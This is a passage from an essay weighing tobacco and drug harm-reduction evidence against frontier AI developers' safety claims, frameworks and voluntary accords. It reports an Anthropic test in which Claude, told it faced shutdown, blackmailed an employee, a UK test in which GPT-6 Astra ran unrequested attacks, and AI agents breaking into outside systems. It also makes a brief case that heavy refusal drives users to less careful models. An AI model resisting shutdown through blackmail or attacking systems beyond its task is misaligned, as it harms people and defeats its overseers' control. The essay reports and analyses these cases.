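*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller, Przulj and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to an e-cigarette starter pack or up to three months of nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum. Both groups also had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. A year later, breath tests confirmed that 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine-replacement group.

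The e-cigarette group did worse if the aim is to end nicotine use. Of the 79 people who quit smoking with e-cigarettes, 63 were still vaping after a year. Only 4 of the 44 who quit with nicotine replacement were still using it, though 9 had taken up vaping. So at most 16 of the 438 people analysed in the e-cigarette group had given up smoking and used neither product, compared with at least 31 of 446 in the nicotine replacement group. Someone who wants people off nicotine could reasonably prefer nicotine replacement, but e-cigarettes are the better choice for reducing deaths from smoking, unless long-term vaping turns out to be much more dangerous than it now seems.

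Later trials support this one's finding on smoking. Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) wrote *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, Cochrane's latest review of the subject, which pooled nine trials comparing e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement. They estimated that about 9 in 100 smokers would quit for at least six months with e-cigarettes and 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement, and rated this evidence as high-certainty. They found no sign of serious harm, but called for longer and larger trials.

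### Who starts vaping

Trials of this kind enrol smokers, so they can't measure how many non-smokers start. Surveys of teenagers give a rough idea. In the United States, 20% of middle and high school students vaped in 2019, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. By 2025, 5.2% vaped and only 1.4% smoked cigarettes, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. If vaping drew large numbers of teenagers into smoking, the 2019 surge should have produced many more young smokers by now. Smoking might still have fallen faster without vaping.

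Vaping can also increase faster than the number of people who vape. HealthDay's *Vaping Use Increased in Youth and Adults Since 2013* (2026) reports a study of Americans aged 12 and over, covering 2013–14 to 2022–23. The number of people who had vaped in the past month rose by 45%, but the total number of days on which people vaped rose by 183%, so the average vaper vaped on nearly twice as many days. Truth Initiative's *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of students who vaped in 2025 did so daily. Not every survey shows a decline. HealthDay's *Vaping More Popular Among Teen Girls Than Boys, Study Finds* (2026) reports that regular vaping among girls aged 15 to 17 rose from nearly 5% in 2021 to just under 8% in 2024.

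According to *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026), by the charity Action on Smoking and Health, Britain has about 5.5 million adult vapers, of whom 3.3 million used to smoke, 1.7 million still do and 400,000 never have. The report also shows that the share of adults who smoke, vape or do both has stayed between 17% and 21% since 2015, while the share who smoke has fallen from 18% to 11%. We would expect this pattern if most vapers are switching from smoking.

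Nobody knows how many of the 3.3 million ex-smokers who vape would otherwise still be smoking, but we can calculate how many it would take for vaping to reduce total harm among adults. If we assume, pessimistically, that vaping does a fifth as much harm as smoking, and that the 1.7 million who do both would smoke just as much if they didn't vape, the answer is about a third of the ex-smokers. If vaping does only a twentieth as much harm as smoking, 8% is enough.

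That calculation leaves out children. ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among young people* (2026) found that 6% of British 11- to 17-year-olds vape, but only 1.4% of those who have never smoked do. Of the children who had tried vaping, 30% did so before their first cigarette, up from 21% a year earlier. This could be a gateway effect, but the order doesn't prove it, since a teenager inclined to try nicotine may try whichever product a friend has.

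### Snus and the population-benefit rule

Snus is moist tobacco that people hold under the lip. Swedish manufacturers adopted a voluntary standard that keeps it low in cancer-causing nitrosamines. Kozlowski and Abrams consider the long-term Swedish evidence convincing and count snus as a success for harm reduction. In the European Commission's 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 8% of Swedes smoked, compared with 24% of people across the European Union, which bans the sale of snus everywhere except Sweden. Snus can't be the only reason for Sweden's low smoking rate, because Swedish women also smoke little, and until recently few of them used snus.

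American law requires a calculation like the one for the invented town. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful must show the FDA that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to individual users and benefits the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. The FDA therefore has to consider whether smokers who would have quit will switch instead, and whether non-users will start.

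The first requirement would have excluded low-tar cigarettes, because people did not smoke them the way the testing machine did. The second would exclude a product like the one that did half as much harm as smoking. That product helped everyone who would otherwise have kept smoking cigarettes, but it left the town as a whole worse off. Snus met both requirements, and in 2019 the FDA allowed one Swedish brand to claim that using it instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer and several other diseases.

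The FDA weighs the same two groups when it decides whether a company may sell a new tobacco product, and its recent decision on fruit flavours shows how hard that can be. WTOP News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) reports that the agency authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, although it said in its own memo that they were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping smokers quit. A paediatrician quoted in the article objects that sweet flavours are what attract young people. The FDA is relying on locks in the four flavoured products it recently authorised, which work only after an age check and repeat biometric checks to make sure the user is at least 21. If the locks fail, the flavours could add starters without adding many switchers. Most e-cigarettes on sale in the United States have no FDA authorisation, and the locks do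 not affect them.

Cawley and Dragone cite a 2022 World Health Organization count of 32 countries that ban e-cigarettes completely, including Brazil and India. Britain allows them but has banned disposable ones and began taxing vape liquid this month. ASH wants tighter limits on promotion to children, but warns against discouraging smokers from switching. That is a real danger, since 52% of British smokers already believe that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking.

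### Reformulated OxyContin

Companies have sold dangerous drugs as safer substitutes. Cawley and Dragone note that companies originally marketed heroin as a safe, non-addictive alternative to morphine, and OxyContin as safer and less addictive than older opioid painkillers. Many people became addicted to OxyContin, and some crushed the pills to snort or inject them. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with ones that are hard to crush or dissolve.

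Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rarer. Misuse fell most where it had been most common, but heroin deaths also rose most in those states, starting soon after the new pills arrived. They attributed as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pills, and found little evidence that overdose deaths fell overall.

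States with more misuse might have had more heroin deaths anyway, though the timing makes this less likely. The comparison also gives little information about people who never began misusing OxyContin because the new pills were harder to crush. But unlike a clean needle, the new pills took away something some users wanted and could still get from heroin. If heroin is five times as deadly as the old pills, the new pills do more harm than good once more than a fifth of the people they deter switch to heroin.

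An AI developer could make a similar mistake by having its model refuse so many requests that customers move to one with fewer safeguards. Refusing is most useful when customers can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

### The case for a more careful developer

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they said would take safety more seriously. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that some dangers appear only in powerful models, so safety researchers need access to such models. The company also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This makes Anthropic something like a less harmful substitute for its rivals.

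The Astral Codex Ten essay that compared AI safety with an alliance of environmentalists and oil companies gives a reason to protect such developers. According to the essay, a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the ones capable of shame and hand the lead to companies that care less. It illustrates the choice with made-up dates: would readers prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044? A 30-year delay might change the answer, the essay concedes, because alignment research could advance a long way in that time.

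The same essay also contains evidence for the critics' view. People worried about AI safety helped found DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and according to the essay, OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. A series of founders who each intend to be more careful than the last could produce three competing companies where there might have been one.

Nobody seems to have applied the substitution model to AI companies, so the comparison in this table is an inference.

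| Tobacco | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A smoker who would have kept smoking switches | A customer or researcher leaves a less careful developer |
| A smoker who would have quit switches | A researcher who would have left frontier AI joins the careful developer |
| A non-smoker starts | A customer, recruit or investor enters the field because one company seems responsible |
| A vaper moves on to cigarettes | The careful developer's success brings money and customers to its rivals |

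Enjoyableness is a problem, because a careful developer can draw customers away from its rivals only if its models are about as good as theirs, so it has to keep up in the race it worries about. Substitutability is more favourable, since a business can often replace one company's model with another's. The closest parallel to addictiveness is that a good experience with one model can make a business want more AI from all developers.

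Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals would do 100 units of AI development on their own, with 1 unit of danger in each. A careful developer then does 40 units at half the danger, and 30 of those replace work that rivals would have done. Total danger falls from 100 to 90. But if the extra competition makes the rivals work 20% faster, the total rises to 104. A speed-up of about 14% would cancel the benefit.

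Alignment pessimists may also doubt that the careful developer's work is only half as dangerous as its rivals'. If it is 90% as dangerous, total danger is 106 even when nobody speeds up.

### Revenue, rankings and influence

Anthropic has attracted customers. Reuters, citing one source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was above $40 billion, according to the Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, later reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. The companies may calculate these figures differently, so it isn't clear which has more revenue.

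OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic therefore can't have grown just by taking OpenAI's existing business, and much of its revenue must come from growth in the market. Without Anthropic, that growth might have gone to OpenAI or Google, in which case Anthropic did displace them. Some of it might also never have happened.

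The capability rankings are more awkward for Anthropic's defenders. On 7 September 2026, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on a combined index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone. *Core Views* says that Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude once the gap with other public models had narrowed. A company that stays behind its rivals gives them little reason to hurry, but one that leads probably gives them more. A defender can answer that the leader has more influence over rivals, laws and industry standards.

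There is some evidence of that influence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination on the pace of AI development, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Altman might have ignored the same proposal from a campaign group. But he has only made a pledge so far, and he had other reasons to make it after a summer of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents.

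Competitors can also influence Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is reasonable in that a pause by one company might only give the lead to a less careful one. But it also makes Anthropic more like its rivals when its caution would matter most.

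None of this shows whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it, because nobody can observe the world without it. Hajek and colleagues could give half of their smokers something else, and economists can compare places that tax vaping differently, but there is no similar comparison for Anthropic. Researchers could at least study smaller changes. For example, they could find out whether the customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided to shelve, wait or buy from someone else. They could also ask new recruits at Anthropic where they would have worked otherwise, though people don't always judge this well.

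A pessimist could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still not want it to close while its rivals carry on. If it closed, many of its staff and customers would probably go to those rivals, much as some OxyContin users went to heroin.

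## How filters and low-tar brands protected the tobacco industry

Low-tar cigarettes did little or nothing for smokers' health, but they made the companies that sold them seem more legitimate, which helped those companies survive the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer. Critics of AI safety work fear that it does the same for AI developers.

### The cancer scare and the Frank Statement

In 1950, research teams in the United States and Britain published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. *Reader's Digest* reported the findings to millions of readers in 1952, and American cigarette sales fell in 1953 and again in 1954. Tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. A document from the firm's files describes the task as restoring confidence and freeing smokers from the guilty fear they would feel whenever they lit a cigarette.

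The companies answered on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954), 14 tobacco companies and trade associations told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also announced the committee (TIRC), a new body that would pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

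Many executives apparently expected the claim that smoking was harmful to be disproved, but some of their own scientists did not. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical evidence tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

The companies chose the committee's scientific advisers, and none of the original advisers was known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired them, testified in 1960 that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. The committee also funded no studies of disease among smokers. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with how smoking affects health.

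Time's *The Controversial Princess* reported that the industry had spent $3.7 million on the committee, which was "widely regarded as only a smokescreen". The companies could still tell the public for decades that research was under way. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

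### How filters took over the market

Tobacco companies sold filters as protection against diseases that they denied cigarettes caused. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society points out that they claimed to remove parts of the smoke that they never admitted were harmful. Viceroy's advertisements promised "Double-Barreled Health Protection". In 1958 Philip Morris launched a new Parliament filter, with test tubes bubbling in the foyer and staff in white laboratory coats, at the Plaza Hotel, where the industry's leaders had planned their response to the cancer scare five years earlier.

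Smokers switched quickly. The table's figures up to 1962 are shares of production from *Consumption of Tobacco Products in the United States*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The later figures are market shares calculated from *Illusion of filtration*, a study of tobacco industry documents.

| Year | Filtered share of US cigarettes |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.5% |
| 1952 | 1.3% |
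| 1956 | 27.6% |
| 1958 | 45.3% |
| 1962 | 54.6% |
| 1965 | 64% |
| 1990 | 95% |
| 2021 | 99.8% |

Total sales recovered too. By 1962 Americans aged 15 and over smoked an average of 3,958 cigarettes a year. Filters don't fully explain the recovery, since the companies also nearly tripled their advertising between 1952 and 1959 and nicotine is addictive. But the companies promoted filters as the solution to the health problem, and most smokers accepted that claim.

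Many of the filters did very little. A 1958 congressional investigation found that some filtered cigarettes delivered more tar and nicotine than unfiltered ones from the same company (Pollay and Dewhirst, 2001, *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields*). In 1966 a Philip Morris analyst studied the market for a "health cigarette" and concluded that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration". The analyst wrote that a new product should use a radically different filter, but that the filter need not work any better.

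A cigarette that actually delivered less nicotine would have threatened the business. Teague, the chemist who had reviewed the cancer evidence, worried in 1969 that safer cigarettes might wean smokers off nicotine, which could amount to the "long term liquidation of the cigarette industry". In 1981 a researcher at British American Tobacco advised against designing cigarettes that stopped smokers from compensating for lower nicotine.

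Explicit health claims had the drawback of reminding smokers of the danger. Calfee (1985), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the industry's experience in the early 1950s a "self-inflicted injury". The companies learned to imply health instead, with white packs, pale colours and pictures of clean air and water. In the 1970s the makers of True cigarettes ran bolder advertisements that presented quitting and smoking True as equivalent choices.

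### How the government helped

American officials tried to control the claims, with mixed results. In 1955 the FTC told companies to stop advertising tar and filter claims they could not prove. Two years later, *Reader's Digest* published tar figures that favoured Kent, and Kent's sales rose tenfold in 90 days. Its rivals quickly lowered their own tar readings, and Marlboro's fell from 34 mg in 1957 to 19 mg in 1961. The FTC prohibited tar claims altogether in 1960. Because companies could no longer advertise lower tar, they let the readings rise again, and Kent's went from 14 mg in 1961 to 19 mg in 1966.

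The FTC dropped the prohibition in 1966 and began its own machine tests the next year. This let companies support their advertising claims with government results. Carlton's advertisements announced that the latest government laboratory test had confirmed it as the lowest in tar. In some cases the tested version came in a hard box that shops rarely stocked, while the soft packs people could easily buy delivered far more tar. Pollay and Dewhirst found that only rival companies policed such advertising effectively. When Brown & Williamson launched Barclay in 1981 as "99% tar free", its competitors revealed in their complaints to the FTC that they knew the test was flawed.

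The government also joined the search for a safer product. The National Cancer Institute began working with cigarette companies in 1968, and company scientists sat on its advisory group. In 1978 Gio Gori, who led the programme, suggested that people could smoke a limited number of certain low-tar cigarettes each day without measurable extra risk. Other health officials objected, but newspapers had already reported that some cigarettes might be tolerable.

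This public programme had a sincere aim, but it still produced the kind of statement the industry wanted. In 1982 Brown & Williamson planned to use "political and scientific friends" to get public health leaders to say that very low-tar cigarettes carried less risk.

### Whether reassurance kept people smoking

Immediately after the Surgeon General's report in 1964, cigarette sales fell by 10% to 20% across the United States, according to The Saturday Evening Post (1964). The drop was brief, but it gives a rough idea of how many sales were at stake. The industry only had to reassure the smokers who might otherwise quit.

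The tobacco industry's own market research suggests that low-tar brands reassured some smokers. In 1979, researchers working for Philip Morris reported that an ultra-low-tar cigarette seemed to relieve some of the guilt of smoking and "provide an excuse not to quit". A British American Tobacco document from about 1985 describes light cigarettes as a third option besides quitting and cutting down.

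Surveys published in 2009 and 2015 found that many smokers still believed light cigarettes were less harmful. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* (Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2009) reports that in New Zealand, 42% of people who smoked light cigarettes believed this, compared with 26% of people who smoked regular ones. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother* (Green, Fong and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25% of all smokers in a 2010 South Korean survey believed it, and cites figures of 19% for the United States, 46% for Thailand and 56% for China.

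Smokers can hold a false belief without acting on it, so researchers also looked at quitting. *Cessation among smokers of "light" cigarettes* (Tindle, Rigotti and colleagues, 2006) used a 2000 national survey of 32,374 Americans. More than a third of the current and former smokers had used light cigarettes to reduce the risk to their health. Science News' *Smoke Screen* reports that these people were about 54% less likely to have quit than other smokers. That figure compares odds, so it makes the gap sound larger than it is. If half of the other smokers had quit, 54% lower odds would mean that about 32% of those who had used lights for their health had quit.

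The difference is still large, but it doesn't prove that light cigarettes stopped people quitting. Strongly addicted smokers might try light cigarettes because they can't quit. Suppose half of all smokers are strongly addicted, and 30% of them eventually quit whatever they smoke, compared with 60% of the rest. If 70% of the strongly addicted smokers try light cigarettes and 30% of the others do, then 39% of those who tried them will quit, compared with 51% of those who didn't, even though light cigarettes have no effect on quitting.

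Timing could bias the result in the same direction. Low-tar brands were rare before the mid-1970s, so someone who quit in 1965 had little chance to use them and would appear in the survey as a successful quitter who never smoked lights.

In a later study of more than 31,000 smokers, Tindle asked people why they had switched to a lighter brand. Those who switched because they wanted to quit were the most likely to try and the least likely to succeed, according to the Pitt Chronicle's *Switching to Low-tar Cigarettes Halves Chance Of Quitting Smoking, Pitt Study Finds*. Light cigarettes may have weakened their resolve, or these smokers may have been more addicted to begin with.

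However, in the study of lung cancer deaths by Harris and colleagues, low-tar smokers were more likely to go on to quit. In New Zealand, smokers of light and regular cigarettes were about equally likely to have tried quitting. Those who smoked light cigarettes were more likely to plan to quit, but 44% planned to do it more than six months in the future, compared with 35% of those who smoked regular cigarettes.

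The evidence that companies wanted light cigarettes to keep people smoking is stronger than the evidence of how many people kept smoking because of them. But even if only a small number of people put off quitting, light cigarettes would have done more harm than good, because quitting greatly reduced the risk of lung cancer and switching to a low-tar brand made no clear difference to it.

### The 2006 judgment and the ban on "light"

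The US government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. In August 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for decades. She found that the companies had known that smokers of low-tar cigarettes compensate for the reduced nicotine, had concealed this, and had marketed the cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking and protect their revenue.

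Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish statements correcting what they had told the public. The government had also wanted them to give up $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow this. The companies appealed Kessler's judgment. The appeals court upheld most of it in 2009, but the corrections did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

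The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 banned describing cigarettes as "light", "low" or "mild" without FDA approval. The ban took effect in June 2010, 56 years after the Frank Statement. By 2009, at least 33 countries had prohibited such labels. A World Health Organization treaty requires its members to address them.

The belief that light cigarettes were less harmful was harder to remove than the labels. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold, and manufacturers in New Zealand had already begun replacing "light" and "mild" with colours. The cigarettes also still felt mild. Green and colleagues found that 36% of Korean smokers who thought light cigarettes felt smoother also believed that they were less harmful and delivered less tar, compared with only 2% of those who didn't think they felt smoother.

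### The industry adopts the term "harm reduction"

In 2015 Silvy Peeters and Anna Gilmore published a study of how tobacco companies came to use the term "harm reduction", based on internal documents, industry publications and interviews with six people. The turning point seems to have been the Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on supposedly safer tobacco products. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International took the term from that report and began to use it heavily in their public messages.

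Peeters and Gilmore found that the language of harm reduction had two main benefits for tobacco companies. It gave them a way back into discussions with scientists, health groups and policymakers who had stopped talking to them, and it improved their reputations. The researchers concluded that the companies were adapting tactically to a change in policy, without a real commitment to reducing harm.

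The term "harm reduction" began with drug users and health workers who gained nothing from drug sales, which may be why people trust it. They have less reason to trust it when a company applies it to its own products. A company that uses the term for its own purposes can still sell something safer than a cigarette, as the evidence on snus and e-cigarettes suggests.

### Three conditions for legitimation

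Safety claims protected the tobacco industry so well partly because the companies made the claims themselves, controlled much of the research that might have tested them, and offered voluntary action in place of regulation. This explanation is an inference from the tobacco evidence, and nobody seems to have published a study testing whether the same features are present in AI companies.

### Safety frameworks and the pause pledge

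AI developers make most of the safety claims about their own models. They publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, set thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. The developer usually writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether its model has crossed one.

These documents can go against a company's short-term interest. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). No cigarette company in the 1950s made a comparable announcement about a new brand. But OpenAI also decided what restrictions were sufficient, and it began releasing a limited version on 3 September.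 Its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly.

Anthropic's framework shows that a company's promise can last only as long as the company chooses to keep it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and the new version of the policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead. Anthropic could therefore point to the promise for more than two years, and it withdrew the promise before it had stopped the company from building a model.

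Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. This is a charge of safetywashing. Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms. An alignment pessimist would probably disagree with her about that but share her view of the pledge.

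Tobacco executives made a similar promise. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another vice-president repeated the promise in 1972. The promise didn't constrain Philip Morris, because the company decided what counted as knowledge of harm.

Anthropic's case differs in two ways. It changed its policy openly and was criticised for it, when it could have kept the pledge and interpreted it loosely. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after its models broke into other organisations' systems, even though it had already dropped the pledge. This suggests that the company's caution was not just for show. It is also a reason to judge developers by what they do when safety requires sacrifices, because until then sincere and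 insincere promises look the same.

Safety claims have commercial value for Anthropic. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that business customers value trust and reliability. In September 2026, Anthropic was advertising its safeguards as the strongest as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This isn't evidence that the safeguards are weak, since a safe product would also be worth advertising.

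### Who controls AI safety research

AI companies control much of the research on their models, because outsiders can't study an unreleased model without permission. City AM, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that about 60 research teams at Anthropic identify threats, build safeguards and study economic effects.

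The research that AI companies publish is less like the work of Little's tobacco research committee, which avoided studying smoke at all. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be shut down and that the employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic published this result and said that almost all the leading models from other companies behaved the same way. It later reported that it had changed Claude and that the blackmail had stopped when it repeated the test.

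Outsiders have also published unfavourable results. OpenAI let the AI Security Institute test Astra before release with its cybersecurity filters switched off. The model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026).

The condition therefore holds only partly. As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies have not suppressed research on the main dangers the way tobacco companies did. But they can refuse access, so evaluators who will need it again have a reason to be tactful. Internal documents revealed what tobacco scientists had really thought, most of which became public only because of lawsuits in the 1990s. Outsiders have no comparable collection from AI companies.

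### The White House Accord and binding rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding".

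The resemblance to the Frank Statement is fairly close, since in both cases companies responded to public alarm with a joint promise and offered outside experts as a guarantee of good faith. The tobacco industry's advisers were a weak guarantee because the industry chose and paid them. AI auditors will be a stronger guarantee if they get the access they request, can publish what they find and keep their jobs after an unfavourable report.

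The tobacco industry wanted voluntary action because it opposed regulation, whereas some AI companies have asked for binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and said the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Trump had issued an order that month, but it only encouraged companies to share models with government testers. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that Amodei welcomed the order but wanted more, and that Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for legislative proposals on testing. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September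 2026).

Companies can also support regulation out of self-interest. Rogelberg reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using frightening research to get lawmakers to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. Tobacco offers a precedent for this suspicion. Philip Morris supported the 2009 Act while its main rivals opposed it, partly because limits on advertising would help the market leader keep its lead. Yet the Act also banned "light" labels. Lawmakers can use a company's support without trusting its motives, as long as they write the rules themselves.

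The accord could delay binding rules even if some signatories sincerely want them. A legislator who doesn't want to regulate can now say that the companies have already agreed to outside auditors. The accord has not replaced all regulation, since New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027. A better test of its effect will be whether the companies, or politicians they support, cite it when they oppose the next such law.

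### Warnings that tobacco companies never gave

Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he talks about AI's dangers because AI companies could otherwise end up like the cigarette or opioid companies. Those companies, he said, knew about dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them.

Anthropic has a good case on this point. Fortune (2026) notes that Amodei has warned for years about biological weapons, AI escaping human control, job losses and concentrated power. In a January 2026 essay, he added AI companies themselves to the list, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*. By contrast, Philip Morris's chairman still said in 1998 that he didn't know whether anyone had died from smoking.

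But candour does less harm to an AI company's business than to a tobacco company's. A warning that an AI model could help design a weapon also implies that the model is very capable, which may attract customers and investors. Warning people that cigarettes cause cancer has no such commercial benefit. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for this reason, and critics have called Anthropic's approach "safety theater". Amodei told CBS that people can already verify some of the company's claims, while others depend on the future. The warnings are therefore weaker evidence of good faith than similar warnings from a tobacco company would have been, though they still give the public and lawmakers information that smokers didn't get.

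They have not made the industry widely trusted either. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei himself thinks people worry that companies or governments are looking for new ways to take advantage of them.

Another objection is that AI companies don't need the legitimacy that safety research gives them. Governments want military and economic power, businesses want cheaper work, and if those motives are strong enough, development would hardly slow without safety research. Amodei comes close to this view in his January essay, where he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilisation to restrain it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

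Most smokers were also addicted and would have kept smoking without filters. Reassurance mattered for the minority who might have quit. In AI, the equivalent minority probably includes researchers deciding whether to join a developer and legislators deciding whether to vote for binding rules. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety claims influence either group.

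## What abstinence-only teaching and bans achieve

If safety claims help AI companies avoid binding rules, an alignment pessimist may refuse to do safety work and campaign for a halt instead. Critics can compare that choice to abstinence-only sex education.

The comparison mixes up three policies. A school can urge teenagers to abstain and still teach them to use condoms. It can instead leave out the teaching about condoms, which may leave teenagers who have sex less protected. A ban applies to the supplier, and a government that bans a product can still help the people who keep using it.

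### Four abstinence programmes

In 1996 Congress created a fund for abstinence education, which paid out $50 million a year from 1998. A programme qualified only if its "exclusive purpose" was to teach the benefits of abstaining from sex, which ruled out lessons on using contraception. Congress also ordered an evaluation, for which Mathematica Policy Research ran a randomised trial of four programmes. HHS's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (2007) reports the results.

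The final survey covered 1,209 young people randomly assigned to a programme and 848 assigned to a control group. It took place four to six years after they joined the study, when their average age was about 16 and a half. All the programmes offered more than 50 hours of contact, and one met for two and a half hours after school every day for up to four years.

| | Offered a programme | Not offered one |
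|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had it | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Had sex in the past year and always used a condom | 23% | 23% |
| Had sex in the past year and sometimes used a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Had sex in the past year and never used a condom | 4% | 4% |
| Believed condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed condoms never prevent herpes or HPV | 23% | 15% |

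The programmes made no measurable difference to sexual behaviour, which disappointed their supporters but also contradicted critics who had predicted more unprotected sex. The differences in beliefs about condoms were statistically significant. The programmes left some teenagers with the false and dangerous belief that condoms do not protect against HIV, although this had not yet affected their behaviour.

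Both groups also had whatever else their schools taught. In Milwaukee, children in the abstinence programme could still learn about contraception at school from the fifth grade. The trial is therefore better evidence about adding abstinence lessons than about removing everything else. Schools in two of the other places taught much less, but the samples there were too small to rule out modest effects.

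### Virginity pledges and condom use

By 1995, 13% of American adolescents said they had taken a virginity pledge, which is a promise not to have sex, usually until marriage. Pledgers tend to start having sex later than other teenagers. They are also more religious and less experienced before they pledge, so many might have waited anyway.
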